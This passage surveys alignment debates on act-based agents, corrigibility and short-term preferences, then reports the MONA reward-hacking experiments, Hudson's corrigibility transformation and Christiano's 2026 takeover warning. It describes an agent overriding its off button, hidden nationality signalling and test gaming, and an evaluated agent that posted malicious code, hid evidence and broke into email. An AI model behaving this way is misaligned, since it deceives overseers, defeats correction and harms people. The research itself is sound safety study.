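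One reader pointed out that scope and feedback are separate choices. A system can try to learn all of a person's values or only some instrumental ones, and either kind may or may not depend on continuing feedback. For example, an ambitious system might keep consulting people for centuries, and a narrow one might learn to schedule appointments and never consult anyone again. Shah replied that he was ruling out only narrow systems without feedback, and only for long stretches of independent action.

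Shah acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with driving. The driver knows the destination is Los Angeles, but people do not fully know what they want. Their feedback can keep the system on course only if something also protects the process by which they work out what they want.

Feedback does not remove a goal-directed agent's incentive to resist correction. If Hugh's agent maximizes its current estimate of what he wants, it has a reason to switch off the part that learns. The reader suggested making the penalty for tampering larger than anything the agent could gain from tampering, and Shah found this idea promising.

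### What "short-term preferences" meant

Dai and Christiano disagreed in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post about whether people with AI can gain as much long-run influence as an AI that does not share their values. Dai suggested that a person's short-term preferences might be a poor guide in such a contest. Christiano replied that he meant preferences more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "start a car company".

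Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been appointments and software bugs. He suspected that the vague term let Christiano think of very narrow preferences when arguing that his agents would be safe, and of much broader ones when arguing that they could compete. An agent that only does things like refunding Hugh's customers is plausibly safe, but it seems unlikely to keep up with a ruthless competitor. An agent that gathers influence for Hugh might keep up, but it has to judge what will be useful to him years from now, and Hugh may be unable to check those judgments.

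Christiano answered that imitation learning, approval-direction and narrow value learning were three candidates for the distillation step in IDA, and were never meant to exceed the overseer's abilities. The AI people end up using would learn from a much smarter overseer, such as Hugh with a team of AI assistants, so it could know things about gaining influence that Hugh does not.

He also said that by "preferences" he usually meant preferences-on-reflection, which are what a person would want after long, well-informed thought. Preferences-as-elicited are what the person would say if asked now. Christiano thought this was the most important distinction to clarify, and that his account of corrigibility made no sense without it. If an agent falsifies the sales figures and Hugh believes them, he will say that he is well informed and in control of his shop. His preference for being well informed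 has to mean that he wants to actually be informed, even when he cannot tell whether he is.

This is a reasonable defense against the charge of equivocation, but it makes the agent's job harder. An agent can check its predictions of what Hugh would say against what he says, but it can rarely check its predictions of what he would want on reflection, and for those it must also decide which of his present opinions are mistakes. This problem made ambitious value learning so hard, though the agent now faces it for the next action rather than the whole future.

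Christiano did not define a person's "actual preferences" as the result of any particular kind of reflection, since reflection might leave Hugh selfish, with values opposed to his present ones. But he thought an idealized process of reflection was the best way anyone could hope to find of discovering what Hugh wants, because anything else that helped could become part of the process. This leaves open which process to use, which matters if Hugh's conclusions depend on which arguments he hears.

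Issa Rice was still confused, and listed six ways in which preferences, or attempts to satisfy them, could be "short" or "long". Christiano went through the list:

| What varies | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The near future | The distant future | He means short |
| What the agent judges | The next action | Outcomes, by how well they serve a goal | He means short |
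| Reflection | What the person wants now | What they would want after much more thought | "Short-term" says nothing about this, but "on reflection" means long |
| Search | A limited search that misses interesting consequences | A search that finds them | A separate matter of how good the AI is at optimizing |
| What the agent is after | Whatever the person wants (*de dicto*) | The particular thing the person wants (*de re*) | A separate matter, since an agent could serve short-term preferences-on-reflection in either sense |
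| Human judgment | The person can understand the reasons for an action without AI help | The person can evaluate them with AI assistants | Neither, though people with AI help may be a good way to find preferences-on-reflection |

The *de dicto* distinction matters when people change their minds. If Hugh wants to sell more lamps and then loses interest, an agent that pursues the particular thing he wanted will keep selling lamps, while an agent that pursues whatever he wants will stop. Christiano similarly thought it was much worse to estimate a user's values and then optimize them than to optimize "what the user wants". An agent optimizing what the user wants might get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user later.

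Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, did not see why "short" should refer to time. People like the taste of candy, and would still like it on reflection, but they limit how much they eat because of its later effects. An agent that ignored the distant future would conclude that they want to live on candy and junk food. Extending the near future from ten minutes to a hundred years would not solve the problem, because the agent would still ignore everything people care about beyond that point.

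Christiano said that he had not considered this reading. He meant preferences about what happens soon, but these depend partly on later consequences. Someone who turns down candy tonight to protect their teeth has a short-term preference not to eat it. On this understanding, the first two rows of Rice's table are nearly equivalent. Christiano added that "short" matters mainly when an AI estimates preferences imperfectly. An agent with a perfect estimate of what Hugh would want done next would already be taking his whole future into account.

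The term "narrow" also caused confusion. Christiano said he had used it only to distinguish two kinds of value learning, never to mean "short-term". Dai quoted the post on act-based agents in reply, and Christiano conceded that he had used "narrow" to mean "short-term" there and apologized.

Dai later published a list of confusions about Christiano's work that such discussions had cleared up. He thought "act-based agent" had once meant a simpler AI that tries to do the kind of thing a person would do. Most people now used it for an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection, which did not seem to him particularly act-based. He also warned that "corrigible to the user" was misleading, because a real system would have to balance the user's preferences against those of its developer and perhaps the government. A reader of the list found it odd to use the plain word "preferences"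 for the ideal and a longer, more confusing name for what a machine might easily learn by mistake.

### When the agent disagrees about the off button

In 2017 Christiano had argued that an act-based agent will turn off when Hugh presses the button, because that is what Hugh prefers. Dai saw that this argument is undermined if "prefers" means what Hugh would prefer on reflection. If the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that Hugh would on reflection want it to keep running, it will work against his attempt to turn it off. It would then fail to meet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier definition of a corrigible AI as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention.

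Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if people would want it to be on reflection. He thought people might do well to enforce corrigibility even where they would not want it, as a protection against errors. But he did not expect an agent to make such errors often if it was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, and understood people well enough to follow the discussion he was having. When such an agent decided not to be corrigible, people should expect it to be right on average.

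Suppose Hugh sees some odd charges and presses the off button. To use made-up numbers, letting the agent run is worth 1 to him if the charges are legitimate and −100 if they are not, and turning it off is worth 0. An agent that is 95% sure the charges are legitimate will turn off, because running has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. An agent that is 99.9% sure will keep running, because it calculates an expected value of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899. If it is well calibrated, Hugh gains on average from being ignored. If it is overconfident and such charges are legitimate only 95% of the time, he loses 4.05 on average. The agent therefore ignores the button when it is confidently wrong, which is when an off button is most useful.

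Dai added that it was no longer enough for corrigibility to be easy to learn. An agent could learn that Hugh wants to be able to turn it off today, then extrapolate his views badly and conclude that he would change his mind. It might also start with a false picture of his current views, or extrapolate the views of the wrong person. Dai had not seen anyone show that these things were easy to get right. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said that failing to ensure this seemed to be the main way his approach could go wrong.

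## Whether act-based agents can match goal-directed ones, 2019–2026

Dai's questions about "short-term preferences" were part of a larger argument, that agents which serve such preferences will lose to agents that don't. It runs roughly like this:

1. People make many mistakes about how to get what they ultimately want, compared with an ideal strategist who shares their goals.
2. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will respect many of those mistakes.
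3. It will therefore plan worse than an AI that understands the user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill.
4. AIs that do not share human values will be around to exploit the user's errors.

Dai concluded that there was "a fundamental tension" between respecting short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run. Suppose Hugh wants to spend his profits on a bigger shop sign while a competitor's AI is buying up his suppliers. An act-based agent can warn him, but it will order the sign if he still wants it.

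### The strategy-stealing assumption

Dai was responding to Christiano's assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the money into a different bank account.

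Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that if unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, people should be able to keep 99% of the future. They could split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, so no group should end up with less influence than the AI. If this is right, an aligned AI only has to gather influence as well as its rivals do and leave people in control of that influence. An act-based agent could do this without knowing anyone's long-term values.

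Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thought the most important was a failure to align AI at all. Several others arise because having people to protect is a disadvantage. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, but its opponents cannot usefully make the same threat back. People also want things besides influence. Suppose an AI holds 1% of all resources and devotes all of it to the long-run future, while people devote a tenth of their 99%. The AI then supplies 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total effort instead of 1%.

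Christiano thought the assumption "isn't really true" but was close enough that people could act as if it were. A large majority could also stop a minority from doing something bad. Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight each other would probably keep their share. But he wasn't sure how they would reach that position, since he mostly worried about cases where unaligned AIs take the majority.

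Dai's objection is harder to treat as an exception. People sometimes fail to understand a subtle strategy, and an AI that does only what its user can understand cannot copy such a strategy. Christiano replied that short-term preferences include gaining flexible influence and that the final system would learn from a much stronger overseer. But he conceded that an agent built by narrow value learning alone, without the rest of IDA, would probably not be aligned and competitive enough for the strategy-stealing argument to apply.

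He was more hopeful about approval-direction in another exchange. He saw no reason for an approval-directed agent to be at a serious disadvantage against one trained by reinforcement learning, though he thought an imitation learner would be by default. He also thought oversight might add less than 1% to an agent's costs.

These replies deny the second premise. An agent will not respect Hugh's mistake about the sign if Hugh, with a team of AI assistants, would recognize it. But the team has to detect whatever the competitor's AI detects, so the answer to Dai works only as well as IDA does.

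### Judging plans with the current human

Byrnes thinks IDA is a dead end. He expects systems built that way to be too weak to play an important part in either causing or preventing an AI catastrophe, and compares their likely relevance to that of search engines. One of his reasons is that a system cannot learn how to keep learning through imitation alone. In his March 2026 post, he nevertheless tried to rescue approval-direction, starting from a parallel Demski drew in 2018.

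Demski was writing about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with whatever scores it instead of doing its job. He compared two kinds of judge:

| Judge | If the agent maximizes the score the judge eventually gives | If the current judge evaluates each plan |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function | The agent edits the function so that it gives high scores | The unedited function gives the editing plan a low score |
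| A person | The agent deceives or brainwashes the person | The person, not yet brainwashed, gives that plan a low score |

The top right-hand cell describes a known trick for preventing an agent from rewriting its own goal. The cell below it contains approval-direction, and Demski suggested that the same trick might work a second time.

An agent can run a built-in utility function on every plan, but it can't consult a person on every plan. Byrnes restated the two obstacles this creates. The agent needs a learned model of Hugh, which may be wrong, and the model cannot judge ideas that Hugh doesn't have. The second obstacle puts the design at a disadvantage to its competitors. An agent judged only on results can use physics Hugh has never heard of, as long as he likes the outcome, but his ignorance limits the agent's planning when a model of him judges the plans.

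Byrnes's example of pride, in which Alex won't trick an honest hero into admiring him, suggests a partial way around this. Byrnes attributes the pride to Approval Reward, a hypothetical innate drive that makes people feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. The imagined judge does not have to be an expert. A string theorist may take pride in behaving as Jesus would have wanted, even though Jesus never evaluated any string theory. Perhaps an AI could likewise use an imagined supervisor to judge its honesty and something else to judge its physics.

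The commenter who worried that nothing would correct the imagined approval also wondered whether the cleverest people choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check their work in mathematics. If so, people have the same limit as approval-directed AI, and their example doesn't show that anyone can overcome it. And if people are safe partly because their intelligence is limited, someone will copy the AI design and remove the limit on its intelligence.

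Byrnes replied that he cared about what brains can do, even if few people do it. Some people act on their self-image even when they expect those they love most to despise them for it, so the mechanism exists and researchers can study it. That seems right, but it leaves open how to stop the imagined judge from drifting and how much performance an AI would lose.

### The MONA experiments

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on that loss. It tested a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Shah was the senior author. They cited Christiano's 2014 approval-directed agents as having "a similar conceptual target", which they had made precise enough to test, but they did not present their method as a descendant of his.

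Their concern was reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two actions that work only in combination, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. At step *i* the agent learns to maximize

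rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

in expectation, where γ is a discount on later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximize only

rᴵ + rᴬ

for the current step. Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In a made-up example from the shop, Hugh's agent first chooses how to measure customer satisfaction, then handles complaints and earns the measured satisfaction as its reward. Hugh rates surveying all customers 0.8 and surveying only those who have just had refunds 0.5. The first survey will later show satisfaction of 0.5, and the second will show 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning with no discount adds the rewards from both steps, so it picks the biased survey (0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5) over the full one (0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3).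 MONA compares only Hugh's ratings, so it surveys everyone. This works even if Hugh does not detect the trick, as long as he sees no good reason to survey only the refunded customers.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

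In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality (accept Welsh applicants, reject English ones) but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision scored 1 and the other −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

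The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 without setting off the monitor because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English woman as having "very little disposable income." When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4. The ordinary agent also hid the information when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor was not what taught it to do so.

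The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. The researchers also tried letting the agent look several steps ahead. A longer horizon made cheating more common, but when they added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

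Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less reward than an ordinary one. In the loan task it earned up to 0.6 less per application, as intended. But the method also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. The Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have found it, because nobody would have approved it beforehand.

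MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action is the reward the expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. This is because in every situation the agent can choose a better next move than the expert would. The result supports Christiano's view that imitation learners are at a greater disadvantage than approval-directed agents.

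It is less encouraging about his plan to make up the rest with a stronger overseer. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and they approved the summary if the decision was right. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, and the hack came back. They expected similar trouble from a prediction market, where traders might notice the signal and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning how the agent was getting it. So Hugh's assistants have to tell him why a plan is good. If they only predict that he will like the results, he may approve the tricks that MONA is meant to prevent.

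MONA does not stop an agent from cheating in a single step, for example by writing a program that simply lists the expected answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its proposed action, the second gap Christiano acknowledged in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and patch. They intended it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, and experiments with two-step tasks and a toy grid cannot show how much performance those systems would lose by using it.

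### Keeping the goal and accepting correction

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, was less satisfied with this tradeoff. Hudson wrote that agents with short-sighted goals often accept correction but perform worse, and that methods such as MONA can only partly make up the difference. Hudson did not measure the shortfall, but the claim fits what the MONA team said about their own method.

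Hudson's alternative keeps the far-sighted goal and changes how the agent earns its reward. Along with each action *a*, the agent chooses whether to accept or reject any correction that arrives. It then immediately receives

Q(*a*, reject) + δ if it chose to accept, or Q(*a*, reject) if it did not,

where Q is the long-run value it predicts under the original goal and δ is a small bonus. The prediction always assumes that the agent can reject corrections for free, so it gains nothing by fighting them.

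Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, disabling the off switch subtracts 1, and people will ask the agent to stop. Under the original goal, ignoring the request is worth 10, disabling the switch is worth 9, and obeying is worth 0. With a bonus of 0.1, working normally and obeying the request earns 10.1, ignoring it earns 10, and disabling the switch earns at most 9.1. The agent therefore works at full strength until someone tells it to stop, then stops. If disabling the switch subtracted nothing, however, the reward would not discourage the agent from doing it.

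Hudson tested the idea in two gridworlds. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models that write code. With the new goals in their prompts, the models accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when no change came.

The comparison with MONA is a little unfair, because MONA is for cases in which Hugh never notices the agent's misbehavior, while Hudson's agent relies on him to correct it. Hudson's agent keeps its performance by planning for its original goal, flaws included. If surveying only the refunded customers would score higher under that goal, it will survey only them until Hugh notices and corrects it.

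### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano had meanwhile helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

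Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training on ratings rewards an AI for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a UK government safety evaluation of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. An overseer who had to approve these steps beforehand would presumably have refused the first one.

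*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behavior. This weakens his earlier argument to Yudkowsky that if learned predictors made disastrous mistakes about people, there would be plenty of evidence long before the problem became critical. Such evidence is harder to trust if the systems behave differently when tested.

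In an interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, he thought better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hoped AI systems would work out the solution themselves as they rapidly improved.
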